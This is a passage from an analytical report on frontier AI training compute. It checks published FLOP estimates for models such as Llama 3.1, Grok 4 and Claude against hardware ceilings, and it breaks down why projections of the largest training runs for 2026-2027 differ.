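The last row uses a chip count chosen to make the estimate match the actual compute, so the match proves nothing by itself. But an average chip count 13% below the maximum is plausible, since EngGPT2's average during pretraining was 17% below its maximum. A lower MFU would not be enough to correct the estimate, which is still 10% too high at 38% MFU with the same lost time.

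When the inputs are public, the arithmetic comes within about a quarter of the right answer. Suppose instead that a forecaster had known only that Meta had clusters of 24,000 H100s, and had used the central values from the one-gigawatt estimate: a run share of 0.6, an MFU of 35%, a goodput of 0.85 and a run length of 100 days. The projection would have been 3.7e25 FLOP, 10% below the detailed count. This overstates the method's accuracy, because the same run helped to set the central values for run share and run length.

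### Grok 4: probably a circular test

For Grok 4, outsiders know roughly how many chips Colossus 1 had but have to infer nearly everything else from xAI's vague statements. A 6ND check would need the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, which xAI has not published. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions estimates for xAI's largest run from about 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP and calls the higher figure dubious.

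If Epoch AI got its estimate of 5e26 FLOP by multiplying its 246 million H100-hours by an assumed speed, comparing the estimate with the cluster would only recover that assumption. The estimate implies a speed of 57% of the BF16 peak, which is above the top of the range for pretraining. If half of the hours went to reinforcement learning, the middle MFU values would give only about 1.8e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's compute total for a model includes the compute used for any pretrained base model it was built on. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pretraining, most of Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP could be the 3.5e26 already listed for Grok 3, and the total would cover training done over two separate periods.

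### GPT-4.5: almost nothing to test

OpenAI has disclosed even less about GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists it among the models known to have been trained across several clusters, so no single site's capacity is an upper bound on its training compute.

GPT-4.5's name gives a hint about the size of its training run. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one of them is quoted as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase. Half a step would then be a tenfold increase, or 2.1e26 FLOP if GPT-4 took 2.1e25. This is a weak basis for an estimate, partly because the hundredfold increase may include better methods as well as more FLOP.

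At the central values for MFU and goodput, a 100-day training run of 2.1e26 FLOP needs about 83,000 H100s. Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 are 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, so the run would have used 16–22% of it, close to the middle value of 20% for one run's share of a fleet. However, OpenAI released the model in February 2025 and probably trained it when the fleet was smaller. OpenAI's power capacity tripled during 2024, and in the middle of that year the same run would have used nearly 40% of the fleet.

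### Epoch AI's one-year ceiling

Epoch AI compared the training compute of frontier models with a ceiling, the compute a one-year run would use at the same average speed. It took 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. For the 19 with estimates of both compute and run length, it divided compute by run length to get the average speed, then multiplied by the seconds in a year to get the ceiling. Actual compute grew 4.8-fold a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6), and the ceiling grew 3.2-fold a year (2.3 to 4.3). If both trends continue, they meet in March 2029, with an interval from February 2028 to November 2030.

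This comparison is useful for studying run length, but it can't test the conversion formula, because each model's ratio of actual compute to the ceiling is the run length divided by 365 days. The ratio is 24% for Llama 3.1 405B, 25% for Grok 3 and 26% for GPT-4. An error in a model's compute would change its ceiling by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. The ceiling also excludes chips the developer had but didn't use for the run.

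The interval understates the uncertainty in the crossing date, because one line is fitted to 42 models and the other to only 19. Extended to December 2026, the two lines imply training runs of about five months, while Epoch AI's separate trend for run length implies seven and a half months.

### Actual compute against whole sites and fleets

A stricter ceiling counts every chip in a pool. At an MFU of 35% of the BF16 peak and a goodput of 0.85, one H100e supplies 2.5e21 FLOP in 100 days. The table applies this figure to five cases. The Claude rows use the statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each.

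| Run | Pool of hardware | 100-day ceiling | Training compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | One cluster of 24,000 H100s | 6.1e25 | 4.06e25 | 67% |
| Grok 4 | Colossus 1 with 200,000 chips | 5.1e26 | 5e26 (estimate) | 98% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's fleet, end of 2024 | 1.0e27–1.3e27 | 2.1e26 (guess from the name) | 16–22% |
| Most 2026 Claude models | New Carlisle, end of 2025 | 1.2e27 | Below 1e26 | Below 9% |
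| Most 2026 Claude models | Anthropic's fleet, end of 2025 | 3.0e27 | Below 1e26 | Below 4% |

Only the first row uses a compute figure calculated independently of the hardware. Grok 4's 98% is misleading because it compares compute based on Epoch AI's high speed per chip with a ceiling based on ordinary speed. The run used 51% of the chip-hours that 200,000 chips provide in 100 days.

### Why bigger sites did not bring bigger known runs in 2025

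By the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100 equivalents, and Fairwater Atlanta could have supplied around 1.5e27 FLOP in 100 days. The largest known training run was still Grok 4, which was trained on the older and smaller Colossus 1.

Timing accounts for some of this. New Carlisle's first seven buildings were running by October 2025. A 100-day run that started then would have ended in January 2026, and any model from it would have come out later. Comparing a year's largest site with the same year's largest release therefore always makes developers appear to leave hardware unused.

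For most of 2025, developers also had too few chips for a run that followed the old trend. According to Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. With the central values used here, such a run would need 390,000 H100s for 100 days. The same article cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, which would have left only about 280,000 GPUs for all training and experiments. Josh You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up even half of the GPUs for three months.

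Post-training offered a cheaper way to improve models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes some evidence for this, Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137. A developer looking at those numbers in early 2025 had good reason to use its next chips for reinforcement learning.

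Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly reads OpenAI's loss record as showing that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz also cautions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, and the record may not correct for this.

Developers also spent compute on experiments before committing to a large run. In the Transformer article, You describes companies using a lot of compute to find the best training recipes. That fits the spending figures, in which final runs are a small part of R&D compute. Better recipes reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability, so experiments and efficiency gains are hard to separate as explanations.

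Another explanation for the low ratios of 2025 is that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and failed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, calls this basically common knowledge. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused compute to scale up with. If that is right, the low ratios were partly an accident, and forecasters should expect runs to catch up with the hardware. If developers instead preferred smaller models because they were the better investment, the ratios could stay low.

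Larger runs may also have taken place in secret or never led to a released model. Meta never released Behemoth, for example. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI considered it likely that the largest models at any given time would be publicly known. That assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown unreleased internal models on charts.

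The chip shortage is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI in early 2025, because the arithmetic alone nearly rules out a run of 1e27 FLOP. It doesn't work for Anthropic in 2026, because a run of 1e26 FLOP would occupy less than 4% of the company's end-of-2025 fleet for 100 days. Anthropic therefore had enough compute to train much larger models than most of those it released.

Developers can also hold back for reasons unrelated to hardware or returns. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026, over concerns about AI improving itself.

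### What Anthropic's disclosure did to outside estimates

McCandlish's statement allows a rare comparison between outside estimates and a developer's own figure. Applying the central values to Anthropic's end-of-2025 fleet, with a run share of 20%, gives 6e26 FLOP. That is at least six times too high for most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since the fleet was smaller when the earliest of these models trained, and the method is meant to estimate a developer's largest run rather than its typical release.

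A more detailed estimate also turned out too high. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov explains an earlier guess that the first pretraining of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models took 3e26 FLOP. Nesov now thinks that some of these models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, used less than 1e26 FLOP. The token counts and the last two rows below are calculated from Nesov's other figures using 6ND.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
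|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| 6ND | 3.0e26 | 7.3e25 |
| Speed per chip over 100 days, as a share of BF16 peak | 70% | 34% |

Using fewer chips and a lower speed per chip each account for a factor of about two in the fourfold drop. The earlier speed was 35% of the FP8 peak. That percentage is a normal MFU for BF16, but the FP8 peak is twice as high. Tests on large mixture-of-experts models reached 19–25% of the FP8 peak, so 3e26 FLOP would have been too much for 50,000 H100s in 100 days even if Anthropic did train in FP8. The revised speed is almost exactly the middle value for pretraining.

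The revised guess may still be wrong, because Nesov adjusted several inputs to fit one upper limit, and other combinations would fit as well. For Fable 5.0, one of the larger models that may exceed the limit, Nesov uses 3e26 as a working figure. If that figure is correct, the fleet calculation was too high by a factor of two for Anthropic's largest released models, an error within the calculation's uncertainty.

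### How little is known about 2026 models

Compute figures have long been missing for many models. Epoch AI had estimates for 44 of the 70 notable base models published in 2023 and, extending past trends, expected to have them for 61 of 88 in 2025. The estimates that do exist often rest on incomplete details. Only 22 of the 63 frontier models in Epoch AI's study of compute growth had a utilization figure. When the number format was unknown, Epoch AI generally assumed BF16 for chips that support it.

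For 2026, the largest models are the ones most clearly missing. These are some of the figures that disclosures do support:

| Model | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 1e26 | Anthropic's statement |
| MAI-Base-2 | About 4e25 | Published chips and days, assumed MFU |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | About 8e24 | Magic's comparison with GPT-3 |
| Beam, pretraining only | 3.3e24 | 6ND |
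| Marin, 535 billion parameters | 2.5e24 | 6ND |

The DeepSeek figure is inferred from two claims by Magic. Magic says that it matched DeepSeek's model with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, and that its own run used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute. If both claims are right, DeepSeek's model used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-3.

The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 don't fill the gap, because Pachocki's chart for OpenAI and Kaplan's for Anthropic both plot loss against date rather than training compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted to make OpenAI's pretraining progress more transparent. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart but wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*,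 also plot the data by date. They find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Loss levels aren't comparable between the two companies because each measures loss on its own data.

OpenAI's recent gains could come from more FLOP, better methods, or both, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Magic's model and DeepSeek's reached the same level of performance with a fiftyfold difference in compute, so it is risky to infer much larger runs from the faster decline.

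In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for frontier models, the largest run would have passed 2.5e27 FLOP a year after Grok 4's release. Either growth has slowed sharply or developers have stopped revealing their largest runs, and there are too few public figures to determine which.

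## Why published projections for 2026 and 2027 differ

Published figures for the largest training run of 2027 range from about 3e27 to 2e29 FLOP, a factor of nearly 70. Some are upper limits on the compute a pool of hardware could supply, and others are forecasts of the run someone will actually carry out. Mixing the two makes analysts seem to disagree more than they do.

### Ceilings

The highest figure is for a scenario in which the US government pools the country's AI chips in a single project. Berg and Ho (2025) calculated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that such a project could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, but they do not predict that it will happen.

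The first of Berg and Ho's two hardware estimates starts from spending. At its peak, the Apollo program took about 0.8% of US GDP, which today would be $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assume three years of such spending, with 80% going to hardware. Each dollar buys 2.2e10 FLOP/s of 16-bit speed in the first year and 30% more each year after that, for a total of 1.7e22 FLOP/s. Doubling this for 8-bit numbers and assuming an MFU of 40% over 100 days gives 1.2e29 FLOP, the figure they report.

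The second method extrapolates Nvidia's revenue growth to get 27 million H100e. Berg and Ho give the resulting compute as 3e29 FLOP in one place and 2e29 in another. Using the number format, MFU and run length from their first method gives 1.85e29, so 2e29 is the right figure. Reaching 3e29 would require an MFU of 65%.

Berg and Ho's power estimate contains a larger error. They calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, but only after multiplying by a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 0.4. MFU measures useful arithmetic, and a chip running at 40% MFU draws much more than 40% of its peak power. Without that factor, the project needs 18.5 GW of capacity. If average use were 60–80% of capacity, as Epoch AI assumes for data centers, the project would still draw 11–15 GW on average. Both figures exceed the 8.8 GW of new gas power planned for 2027, which Berg and Ho argue could supply the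 whole project.

The estimate of 27 million H100e may be too low. Five leading labs used about 6 million at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks was probably less than half of the world's total. If the world had 12 million then and the number doubled every year, it would reach 48 million by the end of 2027. The United States would need just over half of those to have 27 million.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also projects a run of 2e29 FLOP, but for around 2030. Each row of Belfield's table is a range of costs, and each generation of model has its own column. For the same generation as the run, the table lists a cluster of 10–30 million H100s, which would need between 195 and 585 days to finish it at an MFU of 40% in BF16. The table is easy to misread because the run's row also contains a cluster of 1 million H100s, which belongs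 to a different generation and would need 16 years at the same MFU.

The power figure in that column is harder to defend because Belfield gives 3–8 GW for the 10–30 million H100s, or no more than 300 watts each, but assumes elsewhere that one H100 can draw 700 watts. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would need 7–21 GW.

Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW training run is an upper limit with no target date, though the article mentions projections that training clusters will reach this size by the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimates 5e28 FLOP for the run, rounding the combined FP8 peak of its 3.7 million GB200s to 2e22 FLOP/s. The unrounded peak gives 4.8e28 FLOP.

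This case also helps check the national project's power estimate. The hardware in this case amounts to 9.3 million H100e, so each H100e needs about 1,080 watts of facility power. For the national project, Berg and Ho's 7.4 GW would provide only 274 watts per H100e. The corrected 18.5 GW provides 685 watts, which better chips could plausibly achieve by 2027.

Lee's figure of 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month for Fairwater Wisconsin at the end of 2027 gives another ceiling, 1.6e28 FLOP in 100 days. For the end of 2026, Lee expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to more than double Fairwater Atlanta's 23 runs a month, which implies a ceiling of at least 3.2e27 FLOP in 100 days.

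The Colossus 2 projection seems to have been about right. The site had roughly 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, enough for 47 GPT-4-sized runs a month at GPT-4's estimated MFU of 34%. In November 2026 Epoch AI called it the world's largest AI data center.

### Forecasts

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading AI company whose models eventually automate AI research. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects the company's training runs by multiplying the number of AI chips in the world by the company's share of them and by the fraction of those chips used in the run. Dean gives utilization as 30% in one place and 40% in another, so the table shows both. The table assumes 1e15 FLOP/s of 16-bit speed per chip and counts from the middle of the first month to the middle of the last.

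| Run | Period | H100e in the run | Published | At 30% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 240,000 | 1e27 | 1.3e27 | 1.8e27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 648,000 | 4e27 | 3.6e27 | 4.8e27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 1.9 million | 2e28 | 1.7e28 | 2.2e28 |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 2.3 million | +1e28 | 9.1e27 | 1.2e28 |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 2.9 million | +1e28 | 9.1e27 | 1.2e28 |

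The 30% column fits the published figures slightly better. The plus signs mean that Agent-3 and Agent-4 continue training an earlier model, so Agent-4's total training compute reaches about 4e28 FLOP by the end of 2027. Dean counts 16-bit operations and notes that Agent-2's 2e28 FLOP would be 4e28 in FP8, which assumes that 8-bit training doubles the achieved speed.

Vladimir Nesov published forecasts for 2026 to 2031 around mid-2026, assuming three months of pretraining in FP8 at 40% MFU. He expects a 2026 model to use 200,000 H100s (300 MW) and 1.3e27 FLOP, and a 2027 model to use a gigawatt of Blackwell chips and 6e27 FLOP.

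Nesov gets these hardware figures by estimating a developer's whole fleet and assigning part of it to pretraining. Pretraining gets 300 MW of a 1–2 GW fleet at the end of 2025, and 1 GW of a 3–4 GW fleet a year later. The 3–4 GW estimate is lower than some others. Epoch AI, for example, cites forecasts of 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because Nesov excludes the chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models to their own customers.

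Kumar and Manning (2025) used a different method in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* because they wanted to forecast how many released models would exceed legal thresholds. They project the total compute used in a year to train all released models, then assume that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of it. Their median forecast has ten models above 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2027. Even their 95th percentile forecast has none above 1e28 by then.

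They do not publish a figure for the largest run, but their inputs imply one. The largest 2024 model in their data took 3.8e25 FLOP, a tenth of that year's total. If the total grows 4.1-fold a year, and training's share of all AI compute falls from 40% to 30% in 2027 as they assume, released models will use about 2e28 FLOP in 2027. If the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of that, it will use 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, with a geometric midpoint of 3e27.

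Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023 and tested it on 2020 to 2023. All the actual counts fell inside its 90% intervals, but this is weaker support than a test on years outside the fitted data would give. Their forecast covers only released models prominent enough for Epoch AI's database, so a larger internal run would not contradict it.

Extending a trend requires no hardware assumptions. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, Epoch AI's trend of 5× a year gives 5.6e27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 2.8e28 at the end of 2027. Across the trend's 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year, the 2027 figure ranges from 1.6e28 to 4.4e28. The projection also depends on the starting point, since 5× a year from GPT-4 would give 4.8e28 at the end of 2027.

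By the same trend, training compute would reach Berg and Ho's figure of 2e29 FLOP about 15 months after the end of 2027. They described a national project as speeding up compute growth by two years.

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, also estimates how large a model a data center of roughly 2028 could train. Berg and Ho calculate that such a site could train a model about ten times as large, which puts Aschenbrenner's estimate near 2e28 FLOP.

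### The projections side by side

In the next two tables, a dagger marks a value that follows from an author's other figures or method. The authors state the other values directly.

| Projection | Published | Target | Kind | Hardware pool | Result | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | July 2025 | End of 2027 | Ceiling | 27M H100e | 2e29 | 1.85e29 |
| 10 GW case | Late 2025† | None | Ceiling | 3.7M GB200s | 5e28 | 4.8e28 |
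| Fairwater Wisconsin | December 2025 | End of 2027 | Ceiling | 5.3M H100e† | 1.6e28† | – |
| Colossus 2 | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Ceiling | 1.1M H100e† | 3.2e27† | 3.2e27 |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-2 | April 2025 | March 2027 | Forecast | Fleet of 5.3M H100e† | 2e28 | 1.7e28 |
| Nesov, 2026 model | 2026 | 2026 | Forecast | Fleet of 1–2 GW | 1.3e27 | 1.2e27 |
| Nesov, 2027 model | 2026 | 2027 | Forecast | Fleet of 3–4 GW | 6e27 | 6.5e27 |
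| Model counts | April 2025 | End of 2027 | Forecast | All released models | 1e27–1e28† | – |
| 5× a year from Grok 4 | 2026 | End of 2027 | Trend | – | 2.8e28† | – |
| *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | About 2028 | Estimate for one site | – | 2e28† | – |

Every recomputed result is within about 20% of the published one, except the 3e29 in Berg and Ho's text. Arithmetic errors therefore explain almost none of the spread in FLOP, though they affect the power figures.

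Seven of the projections have enough detail to compare factor by factor. The speed column combines number format and MFU into useful TFLOP/s per H100e.

| Projection | Format | MFU | Speed per H100e† | Days | Run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | FP8† | 40%† | 792 | 100 | 1† |
| 10 GW case | FP8 | 30% | 594 | 100 | 1† |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 16-bit | 34%† | 336 | 100† | 1† |
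| Colossus 2 | 16-bit | 34%† | 336 | 100† | 1† |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-2 | 16-bit | 30% | 300 | 334† | 0.36 |
| Nesov, 2026 model | FP8 | 40% | 792 | 91 | 0.21† |
| Nesov, 2027 model | FP8 | 40% | 792 | 91 | 0.29† |

Lee gives a monthly rate rather than the size of one run, so the 100 days used for the two sites is only a convenient length for comparison. The run shares for Nesov use the geometric midpoint of each fleet range.

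### Splitting the difference between two projections

If we take logarithms, as in the one-gigawatt estimate, the ratio between two results becomes a sum with one term for each factor. Each term is the part of the gap due to that factor.

The national project and the 10 GW case are easy to compare because both assume 100 days and a run share of 1. The national project's FP8 peak is 27 million × 1.979e15, or 5.34e22 FLOP/s, which is 2.67 times the 10 GW case's 2e22. The ratio of their MFUs, 40% to 30%, is 1.33.

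ln(2.67) + ln(1.33) = 0.98 + 0.29 = 1.27

Hardware accounts for 0.98 of the 1.27, or 77%, and MFU for the other 23%. Using the unrounded peak for the 10 GW case raises hardware's share to 79%.

The projections for Fairwater Wisconsin and Agent-2 describe very different training runs but give nearly the same recomputed totals, 1.6e28 and 1.7e28 FLOP. Their hardware pools are also nearly the same, at about 5.3 million H100e each. But Dean's pool for Agent-2 is a company's whole fleet. The run uses only 36% of it and lasts 3.3 times as long as the Fairwater run, so the two differences almost cancel. An analyst who saw only the totals might mistake the projections for independent confirmation of each other.

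### Splitting the whole spread

With more than two projections, the same idea works with variances. If y is the result and x is one of its factors, that factor's part of the spread is

Cov(ln x, ln y) ÷ Var(ln y)

The parts always add up to 100%. A factor gets a large part if its values vary a lot between authors and the authors who choose high values also get high results. It gets a negative part if high values tend to go with low results, because the factor then narrows the spread.

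The second column covers all seven projections. The third column leaves out the national project, which pools the chips of many developers, and the 10 GW case, which has no date. The remaining five projections each concern one site or one developer in 2026 or 2027.

| Factor | All seven | One site or developer | Highest ÷ lowest, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware pool | 69% | 74% | 29 |
| Run share | 25% | 25% | 4.8 |
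| Run length | 4% | 29% | 3.7 |
| Speed per H100e | 2% | −28% | 2.6 |

Hardware is the largest factor in both columns, which is consistent with analysts disagreeing mainly about how many chips there will be. The other percentages depend heavily on individual projections, because there are only seven, including two by Nesov and two by Lee. For example, the 29% for run length comes almost entirely from Dean, because everyone else uses 91 or 100 days.

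Speed's contribution in the third column is negative because Nesov combines the highest speed with fairly small amounts of hardware, while Lee and Dean do the reverse. Authors disagree about speed by a factor of 2.6, but this difference happens to bring their totals closer together.

The 25% of the spread attributed to run share depends on what counts as the pool. If Nesov's pools were the 300 MW and 1 GW training systems instead of the fleets they belong to, the run share for both would be 1. Hardware would then account for about 96% of the spread among all seven projections, and run share's contribution would fall to slightly below zero. The number of chips working on the run, which is the pool times the share, accounts for 94% under either definition.

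The four ceilings assume 100 days and a run share of 1, the latter by definition. The common criticism that nearly all such projections make these assumptions is only partly true of the forecasts. Nesov and Dean give the run between a fifth and a little over a third of a developer's fleet, close to the 10–40% that spending data support, and Dean allows eleven months for the main run. Kumar and Manning also explicitly vary the largest run's share, but they measure it as a share of all released models' training compute in a year.

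### How much depends on the target date

The table has no separate row for the target date because a later date affects a projection through the hardware, by allowing for more and better chips. Comparing the same author's projections for different years still isolates the date's effect.

Lee's figure for Fairwater Wisconsin at the end of 2027 is about 4.9 times the figure for Colossus 2 a year earlier. Nesov's 2027 model uses 4.6 times as much compute as the 2026 model. Dean's Agent-2 run ends 13 months after the Agent-1 run and uses five times as much compute, partly because it lasts longer. All three increases are close to Epoch AI's trend of 5× a year.

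A year's difference in date matters more than which of the three authors is quoted. Their 2027 figures for a single site or developer are 6e27, 1.6e28 and 2e28, so the highest is 3.3 times the lowest. Quoting projections without their dates can easily make them seem to disagree by more than their authors do.

The projections also agree closely on fleet size. Dean expected the leading company to use around 10 GW by December 2027, and Nesov assumes the same for a developer at the end of that year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that is 12 GW of IT power, all running GB200s, OpenAI alone would have about 14.5 million H100e, more than half of the national project's pool.

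### What the authors have in common

The spread between projections shows only where authors differ. If they all make the same optimistic assumption, it raises every result without widening the spread.

None of the seven projections has a separate goodput factor to account for lost time, although Lee's method includes any stops in GPT-4's run. The national project and the 10 GW case both assume 100-day runs. If the runs lasted about nine months, which Epoch AI estimates is the economic limit, each would supply 2.7 times as much compute.

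The FP8 projections also assume very fast training, at 594 to 792 TFLOP/s per H100e. The fastest of NVIDIA's recent tests on mixture-of-experts models works out to about 500, and only a large model that uses all its parameters for every token has reached the speeds these projections assume. The 16-bit projections assume 300 to 336, which is close to what large runs achieve.

The next table shows six of the projections recalculated with the central values from the one-gigawatt estimate: 35% of the BF16 peak, a goodput of 0.85 and 100 days. The run share is 0.6 for sites and 0.2 for fleets. With these values, one million H100e supply 1.5e27 FLOP at a site and 5.1e26 FLOP in a fleet.

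| Projection | Published or implied | With common values | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW case | 5e28 | 1.4e28 | 3.5× |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 1.6e28 | 8.1e27 | 2× |
| Colossus 2 | 3.2e27 | 1.7e27 | 1.9× |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-2 | 2e28 | 2.7e27 | 7.4× |
| Nesov, 2026 model | 1.3e27 | 4.8e26 | 2.7× |
| Nesov, 2027 model | 6e27 | 1.8e27 | 3.3× |

Every result falls by a factor of 2 to 7. For the two sites and the 10 GW case, much of the reduction comes from replacing an upper limit with an estimate for one run, so it is not a criticism of the originals. Nesov's figures fall mainly because they are based on a high speed per chip, and Dean's mainly because they are based on an eleven-month run.

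Using common values widens the gap between the three results for 2027 from a factor of 3.3 to 4.5, because the differences that used to offset each other are gone. The results now range from 1.8e27 to 8.1e27. The remaining difference is in scope. Fairwater Wisconsin could hold as many chips as Dean's whole fleet, and if one developer used most of that site for a single run, the run would far exceed 20% of an ordinary fleet. A forecaster has to decide whether any developer will do that.

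### Forecasts that are already due

Some of these forecasts are for dates that have passed, so they can be compared with public information. Dean expected OpenAI to use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily between Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the average would be about 890,000, so Dean's hardware forecast was close.

The forecast for the training run looks too high. Agent-0 was forecast to have used 1e27 FLOP by May 2025, but the largest known run at that time was Grok 3, at 3.5e26 FLOP, and Grok 4 reached only about 5e26 two months later. A larger run may have stayed secret. If none did, Dean's chip forecast was right, but he overestimated how many chips a developer would use for one run, or for how long.

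Whether anyone would reach 1e27 FLOP was still an open question for forecasters after that date. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative invited predictions on whether this would happen before June 1, 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that two models above that level will have been released by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from none to five.

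They also expect 24 models above 1e26 FLOP by then, with an interval from 12 to 38. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 by the start of 2027 is within that interval. Both forecasts extend trends in Epoch AI's database, so they are not independent. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 1e26 FLOP suggests that the actual number could be toward the low end.

Nesov's forecast for 2026 may also have been too high. Nesov thought Anthropic's Mythos 5 had probably used the full 1.3e27 FLOP. After Anthropic's statement in December, Nesov used a working figure of 3e26 for Fable 5.0, another of the company's larger models. Anthropic has confirmed neither number, but the second is closer to the 4.8e26 calculated from the common values for the same fleet.
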